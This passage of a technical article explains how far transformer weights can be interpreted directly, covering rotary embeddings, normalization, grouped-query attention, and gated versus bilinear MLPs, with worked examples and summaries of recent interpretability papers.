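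The choice of unrotated dimensions also matters. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with the slowest quarter of the planes left unrotated. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.44, against 4.46 with full rotation and 4.86 with no rotation. The gain over full rotation is small, and the context was only 8,000 tokens. But this design freezes the planes that trained models seem to use most for matching content, which should put more of that matching into the fixed term.

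A fixed term can be enough to answer some questions about the score at every offset. For any pair of input vectors, the magnitude of the rotated part is at most the sum, over planes, of the query's length times the key's length in that plane. Suppose the fixed term for X attending to X is 3 and that sum is 1. The score must then lie between 2 and 4, whatever the offset. If the fixed term is 1 and the sum is 3, the fixed term doesn't determine even the score's sign. The same bound holds in a fully rotary head, but with no fixed term it only limits the score's magnitude.

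Some models skip rotation in whole layers. Khan and colleagues cite Cohere's Command A and Meta's Llama 4 among the models that mix rotated and unrotated layers or combine rotary embeddings with other forms of attention, and Solar Open 2 has no position embeddings in any layer. In an unrotated layer, the query-key matrix is again a single fixed matrix, and its factors can be changed in any way that preserves their product. A head there can still respond to position if earlier layers have written positional information into the residual stream, which they can derive from the causal mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. Expanding the matrix over token embeddings doesn't show this information, so the result may only weakly constrain the head's behavior.

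DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention separates the rotated and unrotated parts by design. The model stores one short compressed vector for each past token and can rebuild every head's unrotated keys and values from it. To avoid rebuilding the keys each time, the software can multiply the query weights and the key-rebuilding weights together in advance. A rotation between them would prevent this for the same reason it prevents a single query-key matrix, so DeepSeek put position information in a separate small rotary key.

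Jonasson reports that each head in DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 192 query and key dimensions, 64 of which rotate, and that all the heads in a layer share one rotary key. The other 128 dimensions yield a fixed term that an analyst can read much as in the older design, but this term is only part of the score. The 64 rotated dimensions contain some of the same large, slow planes that Jonasson found in Phi-1 and Llama-2-7B, and these planes can change where a head attends even when the fixed term shows a clear match.

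## What do normalization and key sharing do to attention weights?

The algebra so far has left out normalization, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer. Some models also normalize the queries and keys, or the combined output of the heads. Where a model applies normalization affects how easily its weights can be interpreted.

### Normalization before a layer

A common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each dimension by a learned number called a gain. If $x$ has $n$ dimensions and $\gamma$ lists the gains, a layer with weights $W$ computes

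$$W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{x}{r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}.$$

The gains are the same for every input, so an analyst can multiply them into $W$ once and treat the product as the layer's weights. Researchers call this folding. The divisor $r(x)$ cannot be folded because it depends on everything in the stream at that position. With folded weights, and again leaving out constants and rotation, the attention score is

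$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{r(x_i)\,r(x_j)}.$$

The query-key matrix is still fixed, and the divisors are positive, so they cannot change a score's sign. The query's divisor scales all of that query's scores together, which makes attention sharper or flatter without changing which token scores highest. The key's divisor can change the order of the scores. If two earlier tokens contain the same matching feature but one has a divisor twice as large, that token gets half the score.

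The first layer is an exception in models that add no position vectors to the stream. At that layer, the stream contains only the token's embedding, so each token has one divisor, which an analyst can compute from the weights. In later layers, the divisor depends on what earlier layers added to the stream.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, prove that a head can avoid this interference and match on one kind of information independently of the rest only if the vectors representing each kind have a constant length and lie at right angles to those representing the others. In a small model trained on addition, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within about 20% of the median. When they added random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys, 1% of sharply focused attention patterns switched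 to a different token at a noise level of 11%. They simulated the interference rather than observing it directly, so the result shows how sensitive this model is, and larger models may differ.

Normalization also helps an analyst bound attention scores. RMSNorm gives every vector entering the head length $\sqrt n$ before the gains, so the largest singular value of the folded query-key matrix limits the score on every possible input. An unnormalized head has no such limit because its input vectors can be arbitrarily long.

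RMSNorm also reduces the number of equivalent versions of the model. *KroQuant* (2026) points out that a change of the stream's coordinates passes through RMSNorm only if it preserves lengths, as rotations and reflections do. Composition scores do not change under rotation, so this restriction removes one source of ambiguity in them. If the gains stay separate and all differ, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that the only changes left are those that reorder dimensions and flip their signs.

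### Query-key normalization

Long queries and keys can produce very large attention scores and make training unstable. Query-key normalization prevents this by dividing each query and key by its own size before taking their dot product. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual form, in which each head computes its own divisor for each token, while the heads usually share the learned gains. For a head with $d$ dimensions, the score is

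$$s_{ij}=\sqrt d\;\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top\,\Gamma\,W_K\,x_j}{\lVert W_Qx_i\rVert\,\lVert W_Kx_j\rVert},$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the product of the query gain and the key gain for each dimension. Rotary embeddings would turn the matrix in the numerator into a family indexed by offset. They would leave the two lengths alone, because rotation preserves length.

The score is now a ratio. Suppose all gains are 1 and a head compares a query with the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. We omit the factor $\sqrt d$.

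| Query | Scores without normalization | Attention to the first key | Scores with normalization | Attention to the first key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, length 1 | 1 and 0 | 73% | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| $(10,0)$, length 10 | 10 and 0 | 99.995% | 1 and 0 | 73% |

Multiplying the query weights or the key weights by 10 therefore changes nothing. This undermines the common practice of interpreting heads by their weight norms. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), for example, characterizes each head partly by the norms of its query-key and output-value weights, and treats a low query-key norm with a high output-value norm as a sign of uniform attention. That inference is reasonable for an unnormalized head, but a head with query-key normalization can have tiny query weights and still attend sharply.

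Training can change these norms a great deal. In *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) trained a 17.65-million-parameter model under two rules that differed only in how gradients passed through the query divisor. The query weights ended with a norm of 8.6 under the standard rule and 36.5 under the other. The second model had a higher test loss, so the researchers trained another version that kept only the part of the gradient difference that lengthens the weights. Its query weights were 3.5 times as long as the standard model's, with no detectable difference in loss. These models had no gains, and most of the growth disappeared when the researchers added a learned scale. Multiplying the query weights by a constant still has no effect in a model with that scale.

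With normalization, the contributions of separate features to an attention score also stop adding up. In an unnormalized head, the score is linear in the query and in the key. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses this linearity to break the score into four terms by splitting each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part. One term shows which tokens the head favors regardless of the query.

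Normalizing the query lets a feature affect the attention score even if it is orthogonal to the key. Suppose the key is $(1,0)$ and two features contribute $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ to the query. Without normalization, the score is 3 whether or not the second feature is present. With normalization, the score is 1 for the first feature alone and $3/5=0.6$ for both, because the second feature makes the query longer and normalization divides by that length.

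For any pair of input vectors, the weights still determine the score exactly. Calculating it requires $W_Q^\top W_Q$ and $W_K^\top W_K$ for the two lengths, as well as the matrix in the numerator. The divisor from the earlier RMSNorm cancels because shrinking the whole input shrinks the query and its length equally. Information that the head's query and key weights map to zero therefore no longer affects the score. Menary and colleagues prove a similar result for a design that also normalizes the values. In that design, different kinds of information need only be linearly independent, a much weaker condition than the one for normalizing the layer's input.

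With query-key normalization, the query-key product alone no longer determines a head's attention scores. The original and refactored versions of the "cat" and "dog" head have the same product, but with equal gains, the original scores each token with itself at 1 and the refactored version scores it at 0.71. A refactoring now has to preserve angles as well as the product, so normalization removes many equivalent versions of the head. It also adds the freedom to rescale the query and key weights independently.

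### What the gains can rule out

The gains take over the job of limiting the score. In an appendix, Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, derive the bound

$$|s_{ij}|\le \sqrt d\;\max_k \big|\gamma^Q_k\gamma^K_k\big| ,$$

where $\gamma^Q_k$ and $\gamma^K_k$ are the two gains for dimension $k$. With 64 dimensions and every gain equal to 1, no score can exceed 8 in magnitude. If every gain were 0.35, the limit would be about 1, and the head could never give more than about 3% of its attention to one of 224 tokens. This would be a well-posed weight-based answer that holds for every input.

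Trained gains may be so large that the bound barely limits attention. Liao and Liang calculate that giving 90% of attention to one of 224 keys takes a score advantage of 7.6 if the other keys score equally. After training, the bound was between 33 and 52 in 50 of their 26-million-parameter models. Another model, which started with smaller gains, reached a bound of 36.9 but never learned to retrieve the right value. Its gains allowed sharp attention but did not indicate whether the model would learn to use it.

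### Normalization after the heads

Gemma 3 applies RMSNorm to the attention layer's output after summing the heads. If head $h$ produces the vector $o_h$, its contribution to the residual stream is

$$\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{o_h}{r\big(\sum_{h'}o_{h'}\big)} .$$

The divisor depends on the sum of all the heads' outputs, so the size of one head's contribution depends on what the other heads produce. Suppose one head produces $(3,0)$, another produces $(-2,0)$, and the divisor is simply the length of their sum. That length is 1, so the first head contributes $(3,0)$. Without the second head, the length would be 3 and the first head would contribute only $(1,0)$, so one head can triple another's contribution by opposing it.

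Once the analyst has folded in the gains, the output-value matrix still determines the direction of what a head copies from a given token, but it no longer determines the amount. Multiplying every head's output weights by 10 has no effect, although their relative sizes across heads still matter.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) had to deal with this to study heads separately. The method trains a small add-on to a model so that a chosen behavior depends on fewer connections between components. Before removing any connections, Senthil Kumar checked that the separate heads' outputs added up to the original layer's output. The check applied the model's own output weights to each head's slice of the attention output. For Gemma 3, it then computed the normalization divisor from the complete sum and applied it to every head.

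Across eight models from four families, the summed head outputs matched the original attention layers' outputs to within a relative error of $6\times10^{-7}$, and the final logits matched to within $6\times10^{-4}$. So even when normalization follows the heads, the attention output on a particular run can be split exactly into contributions from each head. But the split requires the normalization divisor, which can only be obtained by running the model, not from the weights alone.

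### Shared keys and values

Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GQA-μP* (2026) lists four query heads per shared key head in Llama-3 8B, eight in Qwen-2.5 72B and twelve in Command R+. If head $h$ belongs to group $g$, its matrices are

$$W_{QK}^{h}=(W_Q^{h})^\top W_K^{g},\qquad W_{OV}^{h}=W_O^{h}W_V^{g}.$$

Each head still has its own query-key and output-value matrices, so the usual questions about matching and copying can still be asked of fixed matrices. The heads in a group form their keys from the same subspace of the attended token, and likewise for their values. A measure such as the projection kernel would therefore show complete overlap between the heads' key subspaces. The architecture guarantees this overlap, so it isn't evidence that the heads learned similar roles.

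Sharing keys leaves fewer ways to change the weights without changing the model's output. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that, for small changes around typical weights, each group has one free invertible matrix between its queries and keys and another between its values and outputs. The result covers attention without rotation or query-key normalization. In the earlier example of 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, sharing keys in groups of four cuts the free dimensions in the query and key weights from 49,152 to 12,288. With rotary embeddings, each plane's free scale and angle must also be the same for all heads in a group. Comparing the sizes of two heads' queries in the same plane is therefore meaningful only if the heads share keys.

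This matters for tools that rank heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how much the loss changes with each weight. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied heads' query weights by a constant and divided their key weights by the same constant. In one test on a text classifier, the original and rescaled models made identical predictions, but pruning by gradient size removed different heads from each. After pruning, one had 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%. Grouped-query attention requires one constant per group, so this rescaling can change the order of groups but not the order of query gradients within a group.

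### Does key sharing concentrate circuits?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the stronger claim that attention design predicts circuit concentration better than model size does. The study compares three Pythia models, which give every head its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, whose heads share them. It measures concentration by counting how many heads must be disabled, starting with the most important, to destroy 80% of performance on a task.

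The tasks are identifying the recipient in a sentence with two names, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), and recalling facts. For fact recall, the table gives results on the facts each model could recall and on the facts all models in its family could recall.

| Model | Query heads per value head | Recipient | Induction | Facts: own / shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | more than 20 | 135 / 135 |
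| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 / 1 |

Pythia-160M had no measurable induction ability to begin with. The paper is also inconsistent about Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose fact recall takes one ablation in the table but eight in the text.

Venkatesh attributes the difference to shared value heads, since disabling one disrupts every query head that uses it. But sharing also makes the counts hard to compare. If each ablation in Qwen2.5-7B disabled a whole group, six ablations would affect up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The advantage on the recipient task would disappear, since one ablation would affect six or seven query heads, compared with two to five in Pythia. Most of the gap on fact recall would remain.

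In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both facts and recipients is in the first layer. Venkatesh's control ablations targeted other layers, so they do not rule out general damage to the model from disabling much of the first layer's attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of key sharing would require matched models trained with and without it. The results justify that experiment but do not establish that key sharing makes circuits easier to find. They also come from running the models, so even a confirmed effect would not mean that the weights themselves are more readable.

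### Holding the divisor fixed

The usual workaround for normalization is to run the model on one input, record each divisor, and treat it as a constant. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 method from Anthropic, does this when it maps how learned features influence one another on a chosen prompt. With the divisors and attention patterns held fixed, the remaining connections between features are linear and their contributions add up. (Another option is to retrain a model to work without normalization, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did with GPT-2 models.)

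The resulting account is exact for the recorded input, but it can be wrong about what would happen if that input changed. In the example with query features $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, the recorded divisor is 5. Removing the second feature shortens the query, which lowers the divisor to 3 and raises the score from 0.6 to 1. Holding the divisor at 5 attributes the whole score of 0.6 to the first feature, which wrongly suggests that removing the second would have no effect.

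Some conclusions carry over to other inputs. All the contributions to a single score have the same divisor, so their signs and relative sizes depend only on the fixed matrix and the feature vectors. Their absolute sizes, and how sharply the head attends, also depend on the divisor. To determine whether a head could ever attend strongly to a particular token, an auditor would need the divisors for inputs that nobody has run.

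## What can be read from the weights of a gated MLP?

In a gated MLP, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies the result by the other. The most common version is SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, and notes that why it works well is still poorly understood. Many mixture-of-experts models also use gated MLPs as their experts, and the same algebra applies to each expert.

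### A neuron that can write in two directions

An ordinary neuron has one reading vector $r$ and one output vector $o$. With a ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(r\cdot x)\,o$ to the residual stream $x$, so whenever it fires, it pushes the stream in the direction $o$. An analyst can multiply $o$ by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens that the neuron directly promotes.

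A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector $g$, an input vector $w$ and an output vector $o$. It adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g\cdot x)\,(w\cdot x)\,o,\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about -0.28. In the table, $g\cdot x$ is the gate reading and $w\cdot x$ is the input reading.

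| Gate reading | Input reading | The neuron adds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | $+1.76\,o$ |
| 2 | -1 | $-1.76\,o$ |
| -1 | +1 | $-0.27\,o$ |
| -1 | -1 | $+0.27\,o$ |

The question "What does this neuron write when it fires?" now has two answers, $o$ and $-o$. The neuron can also write when its gate reading is negative. With a gate reading of -1.28 and an input reading of -10, it would add about $2.8\,o$, more than in any row of the table.

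A model can make use of both signs of a gated neuron's activation. In *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models*, Riggs (2026) points out that one output vector can store two mutually exclusive things, one in each direction. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the token "when" only if its activation is negative. Over 20 million tokens of text, its largest negative activation was -6.14 and its largest positive one was 2.67. Anyone treating it as an ordinary neuron would conclude that it suppresses "when". Many of the neurons they examined had much larger activations in one sign than the other, so one direction often dominates in practice, but they had to run the model to find out which.

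Flipping the signs of both $w$ and $o$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged. In the first row of the table, the input reading becomes -1 and the activation becomes -1.76, but the output vector is now $-o$, so the neuron still adds $1.76\,o$. Asking whether a neuron's output vector points toward "when" is therefore ill-posed, because it can point toward "when" in one copy of a model and away from it in another copy that behaves identically. The angle between $w$ and $o$ is the same in both copies, so we can reasonably ask whether a neuron tends to strengthen or weaken the direction that its input vector detects.

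Multiplying a neuron's input vector $w$ by any nonzero number and dividing its output vector $o$ by the same number does not change what the MLP computes. The gate vector can't be rescaled this way, because doubling the input to Swish does not double its output. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) conjectures that, in general, gate vectors can be reordered only if the input vectors are reordered in the same way. A SwiGLU neuron is thus much better defined than a single query dimension of an attention head without rotary embeddings, since refactoring the head's weights can mix that dimension with all its other query dimensions without changing what the head computes.

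### Six kinds of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze used these angles to classify every neuron in twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the cosine between the input and output vectors, and the absolute value of the cosine between the gate and output vectors, because the sign flip reverses the second cosine. With a threshold of 0.5, this gives six classes. The last column combines their counts of typical and atypical variants among OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons.

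| Class | Input-output cosine | Size of gate-output cosine | Effect when the gate reading is positive | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Strengthens the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Strengthens the input direction if a different gate direction is present | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below -0.5 | Above 0.5 | Weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
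| Conditional depletion | Below -0.5 | Below 0.5 | Weakens the input direction if a different gate direction is present | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Between | Above 0.5 | Adds or removes the gate direction, depending on the input reading | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Between | Below 0.5 | Writes a direction that it does not detect | 54.6% |

The large classes can't be due to chance, because OLMo-7B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors in that many dimensions is typically about 0.016. In all twelve models, the median input-output cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons fell outside the orthogonal-output class, rising to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The calculation takes less than a minute per model.

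Earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT, which have no gating, found that neurons that suppress what they detect are mainly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze therefore doubt that findings about ungated neurons apply to gated ones.

A neuron's class only loosely constrains its behavior. One OLMo-7B neuron belongs to the depletion class, with an input-output cosine of -0.85, and its output vector points away from "again". In contexts where "again" is a plausible next word, its gate reading is slightly negative and its input reading is positive. The resulting negative activation reverses the output vector, so the neuron promotes "again", the opposite of what its class suggests.

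A neuron's gate and input vectors can also have a cosine of zero and still detect the same concept. If the gate vector is $(1,0)$ and the input vector is $(0,1)$, they are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that test for one concept in two different ways, which they call double checking. The product of the gate and input activations is large and positive only when both tests succeed, so the neuron can pick out the concept more precisely. Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies from the last layers because they expected those neurons to be interpretable. They have not yet tested by experiment whether the classes have the roles they suggest.

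### Splitting a neuron's weights into vocabulary directions

Each of a neuron's weight vectors can mix several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that separates these concepts without running the model. It starts by multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per token. If the vector stands for a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to zero. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, a property that kurtosis measures.

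ROTATE searches for a rotated version of the weight vector that has higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving far from the original. The result is a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores so that the next search finds a different channel, and repeats this 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues tested the underlying assumption on output vectors that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

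To test each channel, they had a language model describe it and write 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if its neuron responded significantly more to the matching sentences. For comparison, they selected the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with the same weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each of a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features. They used 100 random neurons per layer and applied ROTATE to the gate vectors.

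| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better of two autoencoder baselines | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

How well ROTATE works depends on the layer. Avrahamy and colleagues picked middle-to-late layers in Llama because the residual stream there aligns best with the unembedding matrix. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes the vocabulary scores meaningful in an early layer too. ROTATE did better than random in early, middle and late layers, with the largest gains in the middle and late ones. It relies on the vocabulary to label directions in the residual stream, so it should work less well where a layer represents something no set of tokens expresses.

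The channels also have causal effects. When the researchers removed the gate vector's channel most aligned with an input, the neuron's activation on that input fell toward zero, while removing a different channel barely changed it. They also had the model put output vectors into words, and removing a channel from an output vector cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90%.

The channels can be found without data, but the language model that described them received both each channel's top tokens and the texts that most activated it. The scores therefore measure a combination of weight analysis and observation. For full descriptions of a neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues address the two-directions problem in a practical way, writing one description for positive activations and another for negative ones. They use the gate vector to determine whether the neuron fires and the input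 vector to determine the sign. On inputs that activated a neuron strongly but not maximally, an automated judge preferred these descriptions to the best activation-based ones 63% to 69% of the time.

### Why a SwiGLU layer has no single interaction matrix

Reading neurons one by one leaves out how they work together. A circuit analyst would like to know which combinations of input features cause an MLP layer to write in some direction $u$. Because $\mathrm{Swish}(z)$ is $z$ times a number between 0 and 1, we can write the layer's output along $u$, summed over its neurons $a$, as

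$$x^\top\Big[\sum_a (u\cdot o_a)\,s_a(x)\;g_a w_a^\top\Big]x,\qquad s_a(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_a\cdot x}} .$$

The bracket is an interaction matrix, which gives the effect of every pair of input directions on $u$. But it contains $s_a(x)$, so it is a family of matrices, one for each input. Suppose a neuron multiplies "feature 1 is present" by "feature 2 is present". The strength of their interaction is 0.88 when the neuron's gate reading is 2, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.27 when it is -1. Rotary embeddings also produce a family of matrices, but those are indexed by offsets, which an analyst can list in advance. Here, the index is a separate number for every neuron, and each number depends on the whole residual stream. Running the model on one input supplies those numbers, but the resulting matrix is exact only for that input.

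Normalization adds to the problem because its divisor changes the balance between neurons as well as the size of the output. Suppose two neurons have gate readings of 2 and -2 and equal input readings. The first contributes 7.4 times as much as the second. If a larger divisor halves all the readings, it contributes only 2.7 times as much.

### Dropping the nonlinearity

If $s_a(x)$ were constant, the family would reduce to one matrix. This happens in a bilinear MLP, which is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed bilinear MLPs as a way to extend the circuits framework from attention-only models to MLPs. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) showed how to analyze their weights.

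A bilinear neuron multiplies its two readings directly. Along an output direction $u$, the layer computes

$$\sum_a (u\cdot o_a)(g_a\cdot x)(w_a\cdot x)=x^\top Q_u\,x,\qquad Q_u=\sum_a (u\cdot o_a)\,g_aw_a^\top .$$

$Q_u$ is the same for every input. Stacking the matrices for all output dimensions gives a third-order tensor (an array with three indices) that describes the layer exactly. For a stream with 4,096 dimensions, this tensor would have about 69 billion entries, so analysts usually compute $Q_u$ for one output direction at a time.

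$Q_u$ still contains redundant information. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part, whose transpose is its negative. If $A$ is antisymmetric, then

$$x^\top A\,x=(x^\top A\,x)^\top=x^\top A^\top x=-x^\top A\,x,$$

so $x^\top A\,x$ must be zero. Only the symmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q_u+Q_u^\top)$, affects the output. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$ at right angles to one another, so

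$$x^\top Q_u\,x=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

Each term depends on only one direction. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, a few directions account for nearly all of the layer's output along $u$.

Take a single neuron with gate vector $(1,0)$, input vector $(0,1)$ and an output of one unit along $u$. It computes $x_1x_2$, and the two steps are

$$Q_u=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2 .$$

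The eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the two terms are $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$, which cancel. If both are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The neuron acts as an AND gate, which appears in the weights as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size.

The example also shows that a bilinear layer's function does not determine its neurons. The single neuron on the left-hand side, which multiplies two different readings, computes the same function as the two neurons on the right-hand side, which each square a sum. Counting or describing individual neurons is therefore ill-posed. However, *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result about polynomials to show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors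 are equal.

Eigenvectors depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, but RMSNorm allows only coordinate changes that preserve length, and these do not change the eigenvalues. The normalization divisor is not a problem either, because in a layer without biases, dividing the input by $r$ divides the whole output by $r^2$ and does not change the terms' relative sizes.

### What the eigenvectors showed

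Pearce and colleagues first trained small image classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used each digit's unembedding direction as $u$. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom curve. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs, depending on model size. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%.

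The researchers could also predict failures from the weights. Models trained without added noise had eigenvectors that focused on a few pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers built image masks from such eigenvectors without running the model. Adding these masks to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding randomly scrambled versions did, and it pushed the errors toward the intended digit. These predictions meet the requirement that an answer constrain behavior.

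A second test used a task with a known answer, taken from a 2023 interpretability challenge. Participants had to discover the rule a classifier used to label digits, which was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. An earlier solution had relied on the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture. Each term squares the input's dot product with its eigenvector, so one eigenvector covers both the picture and its negative. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so the result only shows that a bilinear model's solution to the task can be interpreted this way.

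For language, they examined a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One feature in its fourth layer promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation word such as "not". The weights show that it responds when the text has a negation and the model was otherwise about to predict a negative word, but not when only one of these is true. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and -0.66, which nearly match the pattern of the AND gate. The two corresponding eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active.

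Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also checked many features in three language models with up to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. These correlations depend heavily on how the features were found. In one model, training the sparse autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

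Reliance on the autoencoder is also the main reason not to call this method fully weight-based. In a shallow classifier, the unembedding supplies meaningful output directions. In the middle of a deep model, Pearce and colleagues had to find them by training the autoencoder on the model's activations. The weights determine exactly which inputs produce a given output direction $u$, but not which $u$ to study. Researchers can rank output directions by size from the tensor alone, but on MNIST the leading ones mixed several digits, such as those with a prominent vertical line. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to represent one concept, especially if many eigenvalues are large.

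### Approximating or converting an existing model

Nearly all deployed models use SwiGLU, so an auditor might hope for a bilinear approximation. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the quadratic function that best matches an ordinary or gated MLP. For an ordinary MLP trained on MNIST, this approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs. A linear approximation also identified directions that the network needed, and removing four of them from the images brought the network's accuracy below 50%.

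The formulas assume that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution with a known mean and covariance. For a layer deep in a language model, the mean and covariance come from running the model. The approximation may also fail on unusual inputs, which are often the ones an auditor cares about.

A single matrix is a fair substitute for many ordinary MLP layers. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted a matrix to each MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium using 10,000 tokens of text. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 with its matrix raised perplexity by only 1.6% to 2.5%, but replacing the first layer of Pythia-2.8B raised it by 513%. Whether a token needed the nonlinearity depended on its context, and a list of tokens that needed it in one text did not work for another. Balogh did not test gated MLPs.

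A developer could also convert a trained model's gated layers to bilinear ones. Swish belongs to a family of functions $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, with $\beta=1$ in most current models. At $\beta=0$ the function is just $z/2$, so every $s_a(x)$ is $\tfrac12$ and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens of additional training, then continued for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that received the same training with $\beta$ unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. The additional training used 400 million tokens in total, far fewer than the 3 trillion of the original training. But conversion could remove or change a hidden behavior in the original model, so an auditor could certify the converted model only if the developer then deployed it.

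### Bilinear models at larger scale

Bilinear MLPs appear to perform almost as well as SwiGLU MLPs at the sizes researchers have tried. In the 30-million-parameter models of Pearce and colleagues, SwiGLU reached the same loss with 6% less data, but the two performed equally well when trained for the same amount of time. In *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four models with about 500 million parameters and found that bilinear and SwiGLU layers were "basically the same".

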